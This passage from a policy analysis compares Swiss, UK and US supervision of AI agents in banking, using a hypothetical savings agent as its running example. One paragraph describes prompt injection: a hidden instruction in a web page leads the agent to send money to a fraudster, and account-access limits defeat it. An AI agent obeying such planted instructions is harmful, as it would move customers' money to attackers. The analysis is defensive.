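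Missed money laundering is hard to notice. If an agent raises 400 alerts a month instead of 500, there may be less suspicious activity, or the agent may have become worse at spotting it. A bank can tell which by testing the agent on cases whose answers the bank already knows. If the agent flagged 45 of 50 such cases when the bank approved it and flags 36 now, the agent has changed. FINMA can rely on binding law here, since firms must be able to explain case by case why they did or did not flag a transaction.

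Limits on access are the closest FINMA comes to asking for hard limits, and they also help when someone attacks the agent. Marianne Bourgoz, who heads FINMA's risk expertise division, warned of instructions hidden in web pages or emails that an agent reads, according to Anadolu's *Rregullatori financiar zviceran paralajmëron për kërcënimet kibernetike nga inteligjenca artificiale*. For example, a savings agent comparing accounts online could read a hidden instruction to send the money to a fraudster. The bank would find no model update or data drift. But if the agent can transfer money only to accounts in the customer's own name, the transfer fails even if the agent attempts it.

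Firms' record on cyberattacks gives some reason to doubt that they would notice a misbehaving agent. In several cases in 2026, firms learned of an attack only when business partners or customers told them, according to Netzwoche's *Finma rechnet mit steigenden Cyberrisiken für den Finanzsektor* (2026). Bourgoz said that smaller firms suffered incidents much more often, because of poorly defined responsibilities, informal procedures and inadequate protection. Yet the 56 banks in FINMA's regime for small, well-managed and stable institutions undergo fewer direct inspections than larger banks. The 56 may not be the small firms with the worst defences, but a light regime based on a bank's size and capital could overlook a risky agent.

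Bourgoz also said that firms should not adopt AI faster than they learn to manage its risks, and that FINMA supervises the risks of a technology, not the technology itself. One such risk is that an incident at an important provider could quickly affect several institutions at once, as Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken* (2026) reports. FINMA says each firm remains responsible for whatever it outsources. It can therefore hold the firm to account, but a small bank has little power over a company that supplies half the market.

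### No general AI act

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council chose to amend existing laws where necessary, encourage voluntary codes and ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, rather than pursue a general AI law like the EU's AI Act. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Switzerland signed the convention on 27 March 2025.

The government planned to release a draft law implementing the convention for consultation by the end of 2026. It then has to consider the responses and send a bill to parliament, so new duties are unlikely to bind firms soon. The convention applies in full to public bodies and leaves states more freedom over private companies. According to the Mondaq article, the changes will probably be targeted, mainly at the laws on data protection and financial services.

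Swiss data protection law already requires a firm to tell people when a decision made entirely by machine has legal effects on them or affects them significantly. The firm must also, in principle, let them ask for a human review. These reviews could expose an agent that had begun to refuse good borrowers, if enough of those borrowers asked. The requirement would be less help to savings customers who never noticed that a transfer had cost them money.

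### Whether non-binding guidance leaves firms guessing

Critics can object that the Swiss approach burdens firms with requirements without giving them certainty. FINMA's guidance is not binding, but ignoring it is risky. The law firm Goldblum warns that undetected bias in a credit-scoring model could lead to sanctions. Following Guidance 08/2024 does not guarantee safety either, because it contains no promise like the FCA's to treat firms that follow it as compliant. FINMA wrote that it would refine its expectations and, "where necessary, make them transparent in the market", which implies that it may hold some expectations before it publishes them.

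Advisers fill in what FINMA's guidance leaves open. FINMA wanted firms to define responsibilities for AI, and the Mondaq article tells firms that this means naming an individual for each important application, "not merely" a committee. That is sensible advice, but it goes further than FINMA's text. The fraud guidance of April 2026 had a similar effect. Kellerhals Carrard's *Vom Risikofaktor zum Rettungsanker* argues that it changed little formally but a great deal in substance, because firms could hardly meet FINMA's expectations on fraud detection without more intelligent systems. On that reading, the guidance has made some use of AI close to compulsory, although it cannot create duties.

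FINMA's defenders can reply that the duty comes from the statute and that the guidance only clarifies it. FINMA supervises global banks, small asset managers and insurers, and one list of tests would be too demanding for some and too lenient for others. It can also revise guidance much faster than parliament can amend a law, which matters when agents change every few weeks. Firms can also consult FINMA, which has invited them to make contact in good time before they use AI in critical processes or to calculate regulatory figures. The Mondaq article describes a documented conversation as the best evidence of good faith.

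The reply is persuasive about which controls a firm needs but weaker about how strict they should be, such as whether a threshold should be 2% or 5%. A large bank can ask FINMA and get an answer that its competitors never see, while a small lender may not know to ask. FINMA could publish anonymised examples of thresholds it had accepted or rejected. Firms would probably copy the numbers, and the principle would start to turn into a rule, as Black observed of other regimes. For the savings agent, a common threshold that proved slightly too lax might still be better than having several hundred firms each guess their own.

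## How UK supervision holds firms and managers to outcomes

Like FINMA, the FCA supervises AI agents under general duties that predate them. But the FCA can fine a bank, which FINMA cannot. The FCA can also act against a named executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, whereas FINMA must prove that a manager's own conduct caused a serious breach.

### The Principles and the Consumer Duty

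The FCA's Handbook opens with twelve Principles for Businesses, each a sentence or two long and binding on the firms the FCA authorises. Principle 3 requires a firm to take reasonable care to control its affairs, with adequate risk management. The FCA relied on it when fining Citigroup over a mistaken order that a trader placed in 2022. For a savings agent, the FCA would ask whether the bank tested the agent, limited what it could do and monitored it. Principle 11 requires a firm to tell the FCA anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know, such as that the agent had cost thousands of customers money, so the FCA may hear of the harm only if the bank notices it.

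Principle 12 is the Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, describes four areas that the Duty covers.

| Area | What the firm must do | A question about the savings agent |
|---|---|---|
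| Products and services | Design them to meet customers' needs | Does the agent suit people who may need their money at short notice? |
| Price and value | Provide fair value | Does the agent earn customers more than it costs them? |
| Understanding | Communicate so that customers can make informed decisions | Do customers know that the agent may pay a penalty to leave a fixed-term account? |
| Support | Help customers get the benefits of what they bought | Can a customer stop the agent and reach someone who can reverse a transfer? |

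Some of these questions have numerical answers. If the agent finds an extra half a percentage point of interest and the bank charges £3 a month for it, only customers with more than £7,200 in savings gain more in interest than they pay in fees.

An average gain can hide losses for some customers. Suppose the agent serves 500,000 people. In a year, 460,000 gain £50 each and 40,000 lose £80 each, mostly because they often need their money early and pay penalties. The average customer is £39.60 better off. Even so, the Duty requires firms to monitor whether some groups do worse than others, so the bank should find the 40,000 and change how the agent treats them. The FCA can ask to see the bank's analysis.

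The word "foreseeable" gives a bank only a weak excuse for emergent behaviour. The bank may not have predicted exactly what the agent would do, but it could predict that an agent tested at high interest rates might go wrong when rates fell. Once the first month's losses are in its data, it can also foresee the second month's. A bank that never looked at the data would have trouble arguing that it could not have known.

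Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty itself. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation, but they must first realise that the agent has cost them money.

### The "reasonable steps" test

Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm divides responsibility for its business among senior managers. Each needs the regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If something goes wrong, the FCA can act against a manager if it can show that:

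1. the firm broke a requirement;
2. the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened; and
3. the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Suppose a vendor updates the model behind the savings agent. Within three days the agent has moved £30 million out of fixed-term accounts, and customers have paid £600,000 in penalties. The FCA's case against the head of retail banking depends largely on what she did before the update. She has a good defence if she had insisted on notice of updates, a daily cap on how much the agent moves, a daily count of penalties and a colleague with the authority to stop the agent, although the bank may still be held responsible for the harm. Accepting the vendor's word that the update was harmless would be a poor defence.

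A case that did not involve AI shows how a UK regulator can penalise an individual manager. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready.

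The regime also affects how a firm weighs the consequences of breaking a requirement. A bank may decide that an extra £3 million of income is worth an expected penalty of £2 million, but an executive who could lose her career will see the choice differently. Mills similarly argues that personal accountability could keep firms in a technological arms race from treating penalties as a cost of doing business. The effect depends on executives believing the regulator will act, and few cases have been decided on whether an executive took reasonable steps.

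A firm also has to decide whose statement of responsibilities covers the agent. The head of retail banking answers for savings customers, the chief operating officer for technology and the chief risk officer for risk controls. Each might assume that another is watching the agent, much as the coding agents in the sepsis experiment left problems to each other. The regime helps only if the firm assigns this responsibility before the agent goes live.

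### Why the FCA has written no AI rules

The FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that its approach would remain technology-neutral, principles-based and focused on outcomes, according to *AI Regulation in Financial Services*, an article by the law firm BCLP. One reason is that existing duties already apply to AI. Another is that AI is changing quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025, when he began his review, and July 2026, when the FCA published it. The FCA normally has to consult before it makes a rule, so a rule about a particular kind of model could be out of date by the time it took effect.

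The industry mostly supports the current system. Mills, who received 140 written submissions, reports that respondents wanted to know how the system applied to AI rather than change it. Firms have an interest in how strictly the FCA regulates them, but they had been asking for this clarity for some time, including at an FCA event that Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* describes.

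In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It called for stress tests designed for AI and for the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what assurance senior managers need. Its demands left the existing principles in place, but it complained that they had not been explained.

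The Bank replied with Breeden's April statement that AI did not yet threaten the financial system. The FCA promised further guidance and maintained that it would not write AI-specific rules, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026).

The FCA also hopes to learn from its AI Live Testing programme, whose technical partner is Advai. According to MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative*, many of the first systems were for retail customers, including tools for resolving debts, giving financial advice and handling complaints. The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each and promised an evaluation report at the end. Ten or twenty firms are a tiny share of the tens of thousands that the FCA regulates. Firms that volunteer are also probably better prepared than most, so the FCA may learn more about good practice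 than bad.

### The five levels of autonomy

The Mills Review looks ahead to 2030 and beyond. It describes five levels of AI autonomy, defined by what the person does, and illustrates each with an example about savings.

| Level | The person's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The AI explains an account's features when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | The AI compares savings products, and the person refines the comparison |
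| 3 | Consultant | The AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The AI prepares a transfer, and the person approves it |
| 5 | Observer | The AI makes transfers within agreed limits and logs them for review |

He then judges how well five parts of the UK framework work at each level. Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep important services running. The advice boundary separates regulated financial advice, which is a personal recommendation, from general information.

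| Part of the framework | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure point |
| Consumer Duty | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure point |
| Advice boundary | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure point | Firms may exploit the gap |
| Regulatory perimeter | Works | More complex | Emerging pressure point | Pressure point | May no longer fit |
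| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Pressure point | Possible failure across the system |

The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty work up to level 3 because a person makes each decision. At level 4 a person still approves each transfer, but the approval can become a formality. If an agent prepares 600 transfers a day and one employee checks them all in an eight-hour shift, she has 48 seconds for each. After five weeks she will have seen 15,000, nearly all of them fine, and may have stopped reading closely. Her manager can show that a person approved every transfer, but not that anyone considered them. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded or rely too readily on the AI's output.

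At level 5 nobody approves individual transfers, so the manager has to take her reasonable steps either in advance or in response to an alarm. The FCA would have to judge the limits, monitoring and stop controls she put in place, which is more technical than judging whether she supervised her staff properly. Mills thinks accountability stays clear at this level but becomes harder to exercise. He expects better assurance tools and more explainable models to help, and recommends that the FCA clarify what reasonable steps mean for more autonomous AI.

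The Consumer Duty is hard to apply to customers' consent to autonomous agents. A customer may agree in January that an agent can "find better rates", and by December it may have made 200 transfers, including some into accounts with conditions she would have refused. Mills suggests that one-off consent may not be enough for an agent that acts continuously, and that customers may lose money before they know it. Personalised prices also make value harder to judge, since a bank may struggle to tell whether a customer pays more because she gets more or because the software has learned that she rarely complains.

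The levels are a useful guide to who decides, but they leave out how much is at stake. An agent that moves £50 a week between a customer's own accounts is at level 5, while one that prepares pension transfers for approval is only at level 4 but could do far more damage. Mills partly allows for this by expecting firms to automate routine, reversible tasks first. The levels also do not show whether an agent has changed. After an update, the savings agent could behave quite differently and still be at level 4, with the same employee approving its transfers.

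### What strains sooner

Operational resilience is strained even at level 1, because a firm can depend on a vendor even when its AI decides little. UK firms must identify their important services, decide how much disruption customers can tolerate, and plan to stay within that limit. Suppose eight banks run their savings services on the same vendor's model. Each has decided that customers can tolerate two days without the service, and each has arranged a second vendor it can switch to within one day. Each plan looks sound on its own, but if all eight banks chose the same second vendor and it has spare capacity for only three, five will miss their limit.

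The Treasury can bring a vendor under direct oversight as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Mills notes that regulators may know little about how many firms depend on the same models. He recommends that the UK authorities agree in advance how to respond to an AI incident that affects several firms, and rehearse that response.

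The regulatory perimeter is harder to apply at level 2, because a single conversation can include some activities that need the FCA's permission and others that don't. The Treasury, not the FCA, decides which activities need permission. Suppose a customer asks a general-purpose chatbot, instead of her bank, to look after her savings. The chatbot's provider needs no permission to explain how fixed-term accounts work. It generally needs none to recommend a particular savings account either, because the rules on investment advice do not cover ordinary deposits. Recommending an investment fund that suits her circumstances probably counts as regulated advice. Reading her balance through a link to her bank, or starting a transfer, is a payment service that requires the FCA's authorisation or registration.

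The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime bind only firms inside the regulatory perimeter, so consumers can lose these protections partway through a conversation. In the research for the review, about 26% of people said they trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few knew that the usual routes to compensation would not apply.

If a wider perimeter required chatbot providers to hold a licence, some might withdraw help that could do a lot of good. Only about 9% of UK consumers take regulated financial advice, and Mills estimates that £300 billion is sitting in low-interest accounts. A chatbot could explain this to people who would never pay an adviser. Mills recommends that the FCA first study how people use these tools. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects that study within three to six months of the review,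 so by January 2027 at the latest. Mills also suggests that the FCA seek direct powers to regulate particular activities without requiring the provider to be fully authorised.

### Watching all the firms at once

The review's seven recommendations also include standards for AI agents and a free, public-interest AI service for financial guidance. The recommendation most relevant to supervision is that the FCA use AI agents itself, which Mills calls an "agentic supervisory model". Today firms send in reports, and supervisors read them and decide whether to follow up. Under the proposed model, firms would supply structured data almost continuously. The FCA's software would compare firms, flag anything unusual and draft a request for information, and a supervisor would decide whether to send it.

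The main advantage is that patterns too faint for one firm to notice can be obvious across many. Suppose 30 banks use the same vendor's model, and an update raises the share of transfers that lose customers money from 1% to 1.3%. Each bank checks 2,000 transfers a month, so it finds about 26 bad ones instead of 20. Even without the update, a bank would find 26 or more about one month in nine, so no bank has much reason to investigate. Across all 30 banks, however, the total rises from about 600 to about 780, which chance would almost never produce, so someone who could see all the figures would know that something had changed.

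This works only if the 30 banks count bad transfers in the same way. One might count penalties while another counts only lower interest. The FCA would have to define the measure in advance, and that definition would be a rule, even if the duty behind it remained a principle. Mills recognises that the model needs timely, structured data and that small firms may need simpler systems and more time.

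The approach could also reach some harms that spread across firms. Mills proposes tools including market surveillance across transaction and order-book data, and pooling complaints, prices and customer outcomes from many firms. These tools might have shown that three bond dealers' prices had moved apart from the rest of the market, although the dealers had broken no rule. The FCA would then need the power to act on what it found. Credit Suisse's supervisors, for example, saw the bank's problems clearly for years but could not fix them. Mills suggests that the FCA and other regulators may need new powers over harm that spreads across firms.

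Mills would let the FCA's AI work at levels 3 and 4 but not level 5, so that people keep making the decisions. He also finds that oversight by firms becomes harder at level 4. A supervisor who approves 60 drafted requests a day is in much the same position as the bank employee with 48 seconds per transfer. Mills says the FCA should hold its own AI to the standards it expects of firms, including explainability and human oversight.

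In October 2026 the FCA's Jessica Rusu gave a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), to accompany new guidance for firms. LawFuel reports that the FCA used the speech to confirm that it was putting the review's recommendations into practice and was itself becoming an "agentic regulator".

### What the FCA told firms in autumn 2026

On 19 October, the FCA published the new guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), a web page with examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The examples came from its supervisory work, its discussions with industry and its AI Lab, which runs AI Live Testing. They covered the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

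The FCA raised "overreliance" on AI providers as one of several problems, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). It had already seen signs of this in its work with about 140 firms during 2025. Its findings, published in April, said that firms struggled to judge whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). With the savings agent, a bank would be relying too much on the vendor if it accepted the vendor's test results after an update instead of running the new version on its own customers' past transactions before letting it move any money.

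The October page came out before the Treasury Committee's deadline and covered the subjects the committee had named, but it is doubtful whether it gave firms the practical help the committee wanted. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argued that the findings did little to clarify what the FCA expects, and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. He has an interest in asking for more certainty because his clients would benefit from it, but his complaint fits the difficulty with level 5, where the meaning of "reasonable steps" is least settled.

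On 24 November the FCA published a second page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which Albu (2026) describes in detail in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that don't just give information but also move money, arrange loans or make investments at speed and scale. It told regulated firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they build or buy it. Firms should be able to show they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates and which controls would contain those risks in real time and under stress.

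The FCA also asked firms to prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. If a customer's agent asks a bank to move £20,000, for example, the bank needs to know that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has agreed to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if the transfer is a mistake. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept such payments, including payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

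The FCA warned technology companies that a firm whose services need authorisation cannot avoid it by describing itself as a technology provider. It said it would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. The FCA also said it expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' output on financial matters. It can enforce this directly only against firms inside the regulatory perimeter, so for many providers the expectation is closer to a request.

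The FCA's most relevant commitment for adaptive agents is to keep assessing services delivered through agents, including how those services change. An agent that starts by explaining accounts and later gains the ability to open them may cross the regulatory perimeter without a new product launch. The FCA did not say how often it would check.

Shortly before, the FCA had also joined a statement on personal AI agents from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose other members are the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection), the Competition and Markets Authority, and Ofcom (communications). One personal agent can concern several of these regulators, for example if it shares a customer's bank records with an advertiser and ranks savings accounts by the commission its maker receives. Mills had recommended that the regulators work together more closely on such agents, because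 no single authority covers everything the agents do.

### Whether the guidance is turning into rules

By the end of November 2026 the FCA had published a lot of material on AI but had not made an AI rule. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, lists an update on AI in April 2024, the AI Lab that October, and a statement on Live Testing and a single AI web page in September 2025. In 2026 the FCA added the findings on 140 firms in April, the examples in October, and the page on agents in November. That month it also added a platform of real examples of AI adoption, which the FCA (2026) described as a world first. It also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology companies.

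There are signs here of principles turning into rules, as Black's account would predict. Latham & Watkins advises firms to map each use of AI against the FCA's good and poor practices and to have evidence ready. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers warn of supervision and enforcement over failings that the FCA has found at more than 200 firms. The FCA said in April that its findings added no regulatory expectations, but in November it described the page on agents as its "expectations".

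But the FCA has settled little in advance so far. An engineer can learn from Albu's account of the November page that a bank must know what an agent may do, but not whether the agent should be able to move £500 or £50,000 without approval. The FCA has made it riskier to ignore certain subjects, such as reliance on vendors, without saying what would be enough to address them. For a firm, this can combine the disadvantages of both approaches. Good and poor practice examples also give less protection than formal guidance in the Handbook. The FCA promises to treat a firm that follows Handbook guidance as compliant, but it is doubtful whether a firm could claim the same for following an example on a web page, which the FCA can edit without consulting anyone.

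Firms disagree about whether they want more guidance from the FCA. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a financial industry body's response to the Mills Review, reports that some members would welcome non-binding, scenario-based examples, while others think the FCA should clarify only where there is evidence of a problem. The second group's caution is reasonable, because if the FCA praised a bank for checking 200 transfers a month, other banks might copy the number, although a bank with ten times as many customers and weekly system updates would need to check far more.

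Real rules may come from technical standards instead. Mills recommends minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers, including a verified link to the customer and a mandate that states what the agent may do, up to what limit, and how the customer can cancel it. A bank's software can check in a fraction of a second that a transfer is below £5,000, is going to an account in the customer's name and is covered by a mandate that is still valid, but it cannot easily decide that quickly whether the transfer is a good outcome for her. Somebody has to define those fields before any agent uses them, and a bank would reject an agent that did not supply them.

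Mills describes this framework as principles-based, but a standard of that kind would work as a rule. He would prefer to develop it through Open Finance, the FCA's project to let customers share their financial data between firms, with an industry committee writing the standards. He concedes that AI agents may spread before Open Finance matures. Until a standard exists, each bank has to decide which agents to trust with its customers' savings.

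## Model risk management and the agents it leaves out

The FCA has told banks to control their agents without saying how much evidence would be enough. US banks have had more detailed guidance since 2011, though for models in general. That April, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly published guidance on how to test a model, who should check the tests and how long the checking should go on. It is known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with guidance that does not cover AI agents.

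### The cycle set up in 2011

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can include expert opinion, but the output has to be a number. A formula that prices a bond is a model, and so is a program that predicts how many savers will leave next month.

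Suppose a bank builds a program of the second kind. It enters the model in an inventory, which also lists models still in development and those recently retired. The developers write down what the model is for, test it and document its assumptions. People who did not build it, and who gain nothing if it passes, then validate it. Validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** The reviewers ask whether the design makes sense. If the model assumes that savers leave only for higher interest rates, it will miss those who are buying a house.
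- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether new products, customers or market conditions mean that the model needs adjusting, and whether anyone has started using it for something else.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of savers would leave and 3.5% did, and the bank had set a tolerance of one percentage point, it has to adjust or rebuild the model.

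The bank keeps checking a model for as long as it uses it, with a review at least once a year. These checks are based on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. The agencies thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A competent reviewer can still fail because they report to the developer's boss, which gives them the wrong incentives, or because nobody listens to them.

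A savings agent fits this cycle only in part. Its output is a transfer, not an estimate, although it may rely on models that produce estimates. The agencies said in 2011 that methods outside their definition of a model should still go through a rigorous control process. The agent's results can also take longer to check. The bank can check a forecast of next month's withdrawals in a month, but if the agent puts a customer's money into a two-year account, the bank may not know for two years whether she would have done better elsewhere. The agent may have changed many times by then.

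### Guidance that examiners could enforce indirectly

SR 11-7 was only guidance, but an examiner who found that a bank had no model inventory could conclude that it was managing its risks in an unsafe or unsound way, which US law lets the agencies act against. The text also read like a list of requirements. It described nearly everything in it as something banks "should" do, including keeping their internal policies consistent with its "supervisory expectations".

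Few banks had reason to test the difference. Examiners give a bank their findings in private, expect it to fix the problems, and return to check. The largest banks had a further incentive, because for most of the 2010s the Federal Reserve could object to their dividend plans if it thought the models and controls behind those plans were weak.

The annual review shows how the guidance came to be read as stricter than its text. In 2011 the agencies asked banks to check each year whether each model was working and whether its existing validation was sufficient, which is much less than validating it again. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), by 2025 the agency had told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. Presumably some banks or examiners had read it as requiring this. Black described the same process under the FSA, where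 rules of thumb grew up around general principles.

### How a faulty model passed review at JPMorgan

JPMorgan ran into trouble with a model change nine months after regulators issued SR 11-7. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had been building up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Other traders nicknamed the trader responsible the "London Whale".

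The bank limited the office's risk partly by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on all but its worst days. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence should lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limits, and at the end of the month it switched to a new VaR model. Its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to a later US Senate subcommittee investigation, although the portfolio was no safer than before.

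The OCC found in its *Consent Order* (2013) that the bank kept the limits it had set under the old model. The same limits now allowed about twice as much risk, so the office could keep adding to its positions without breaching them. By the Senate's figures, the positions' net face value grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. Other risk limits were breached along the way, and the losses eventually exceeded $6 billion.

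Independent reviewers had examined the new model. JPMorgan's own inquiry found that they concentrated on the method and on test results from the investment office, and paid much less attention to how the calculation ran in practice, which was on spreadsheets that staff filled by copying data by hand. The reviewers knew this and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it did not finish doing. The office had also pressed them to hurry.

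One spreadsheet, used to measure how much a rate had moved, mistakenly divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the spreadsheet would divide the 1-point change by 5 and record a 20% move, when dividing by the average of 2.5 would have given 40%. This halved every recorded movement, which made the portfolio look less volatile and lowered its VaR.

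On paper, JPMorgan had much of what SR 11-7 described. But the reviewers lacked influence, because they could not make the office meet the condition they had attached to their approval. No one with the power to stop the change treated the new figure as a warning, although a risk measure that halves over a weekend while the positions do not change needs explaining. The OCC did not question the new model either, and the Senate subcommittee criticised it for this.

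The OCC listed inadequate model risk management among JPMorgan's unsafe or unsound practices but did not accuse the bank of breaching the guidance. The violation of law it cited was of a binding rule on market risk. In the UK, where much of the trading took place, the FCA fined the bank £137.6 million for breaching its general Principles.

A bank could repeat the mistake with an AI agent. Suppose it lets its savings agent make any transfer with a risk score below 30, and the agent's vendor also supplies the score. If an update halves the scores, a transfer that used to score 58 will score 29 and go through, even though the limit in the bank's records has not changed. The update would not affect a limit of £5,000 per transfer, because that limit does not depend on a model's output.

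### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) keeps the main stages of the old cycle but loosens most of them.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What is a model? | A quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A "complex" method of that kind, excluding simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without such theories behind it |
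| Which banks? | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review? | At least once a year | Depends on the model, how often it changes and other constraints |
| Who validates? | Generally staff who did not build or use the model | Rigour matters more than how the bank organises its reviewers |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
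| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the guidance |

A smaller bank may still need the guidance if it has many complex models or does business that community banks normally don't. Otherwise the agencies leave the bank to its own risk management. The 2026 definition of model risk is also narrower, which could matter to customers. The 2011 definition covered any adverse consequence of relying on a wrong or misused model, including damage to the bank's reputation. The new one covers adverse "financial" consequences but doesn't specify whose. If a savings agent causes customers to incur £80 each in penalties, the bank may lose no money until they complain.

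The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds the word "alone" after "non-compliance". This makes explicit what the Federal Reserve put in a footnote, that the agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. KPMG reads the guidance the same way. The agencies had already adopted regulations under which guidance is not binding, so the statement was less of a legal change than it appears.

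The change probably matters more in practice. Under SR 11-7, an examiner could point to a missing model inventory and expect the bank to create one. Now the examiner has to connect the missing inventory to something unsafe, which is easy after a loss like JPMorgan's and difficult before it. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, describes the change as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach. Banks are still bound by the very general principle of safety and soundness, but there is less detailed guidance beneath it.

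Some of the new text would suit agents well. The agencies ask banks to consider risk across all their models, including how the models interact and whether they rely on the same data or assumptions. They also accept that a bank may sometimes need to use a model before validation is finished, and suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

### The footnote on agents

These ideas do not formally apply to agents. In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and said a bank's own risk management should determine what controls they need. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a statistical model that scores loan applicants.

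There is a reasonable case for leaving agents out. Reviewers cannot assess the conceptual soundness of a vendor's language model as they would a formula for default risk, because they don't have its training data or a theory of why it gives the answers it does. Examiners applying the old checklist might have asked banks for documents that nobody could usefully produce. Kaplow's argument also weighs against writing detailed requirements for technology that will have changed within a year or two.

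But rapid change is also why agents need continual checking. SR 26-2 still contains sensible guidance on monitoring, which the agencies could have applied to agents without the rest. Instead, agents have the least specific guidance of any system in a bank, though they are the least familiar. The footnote does not exempt them from the law, and a cautious bank will probably run its agents through its existing model process anyway, but a less cautious bank could read the footnote as permission to skip that process.

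The boundary is also awkward because it can divide a single system. Suppose a bank's statistical model estimates how likely each saver is to need money early, and an agent uses the estimate to decide where to put the money. The guidance covers the estimate but not the decision. If the estimates are accurate but the agent gives them too little weight, customers pay early-withdrawal penalties even though the model passed every test. The guidance also leaves out a simple program that moves any balance above £2,000 into the account with the highest rate. This exclusion comes from the definition of a model, not the footnote, because the program only follows fixed rules.

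The agencies said in April that they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but they do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. In September a group of state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

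### The UK's version and models that recalibrate themselves

The UK's counterpart is the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and like SR 11-7 it sets out expectations, not rules.

The PRA's policy goes further than either US document. It counts a method as a model even if the output is qualitative, so a system that writes an answer or recommends an account can qualify. It also expects firms to consider applying the relevant controls to rule-based software that has a material effect on decisions, which the US agencies left out. And it expects a named senior manager to be responsible for the whole framework. If JPMorgan's investment office had ignored a reviewer's condition under this arrangement, one executive would have had to explain why.

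The PRA also considered models that adjust their own parameters as new data arrives, which it calls dynamic recalibration. These models are the closest that model risk guidance comes to adaptive agents, and it is hard to say when one has changed enough to count as a different model.

Suppose a bank revalidates its savings agent whenever the agent's behaviour changes by more than 5%. The agent recalibrates every week, and each time it moves 1% more money than the week before, so no single change triggers a new validation. After a year, the agent is moving about 68% more money than when the bank approved it (1.01^52 ≈ 1.68). If the bank instead compares each version with the one it last validated, the change passes 5% in the fifth week.

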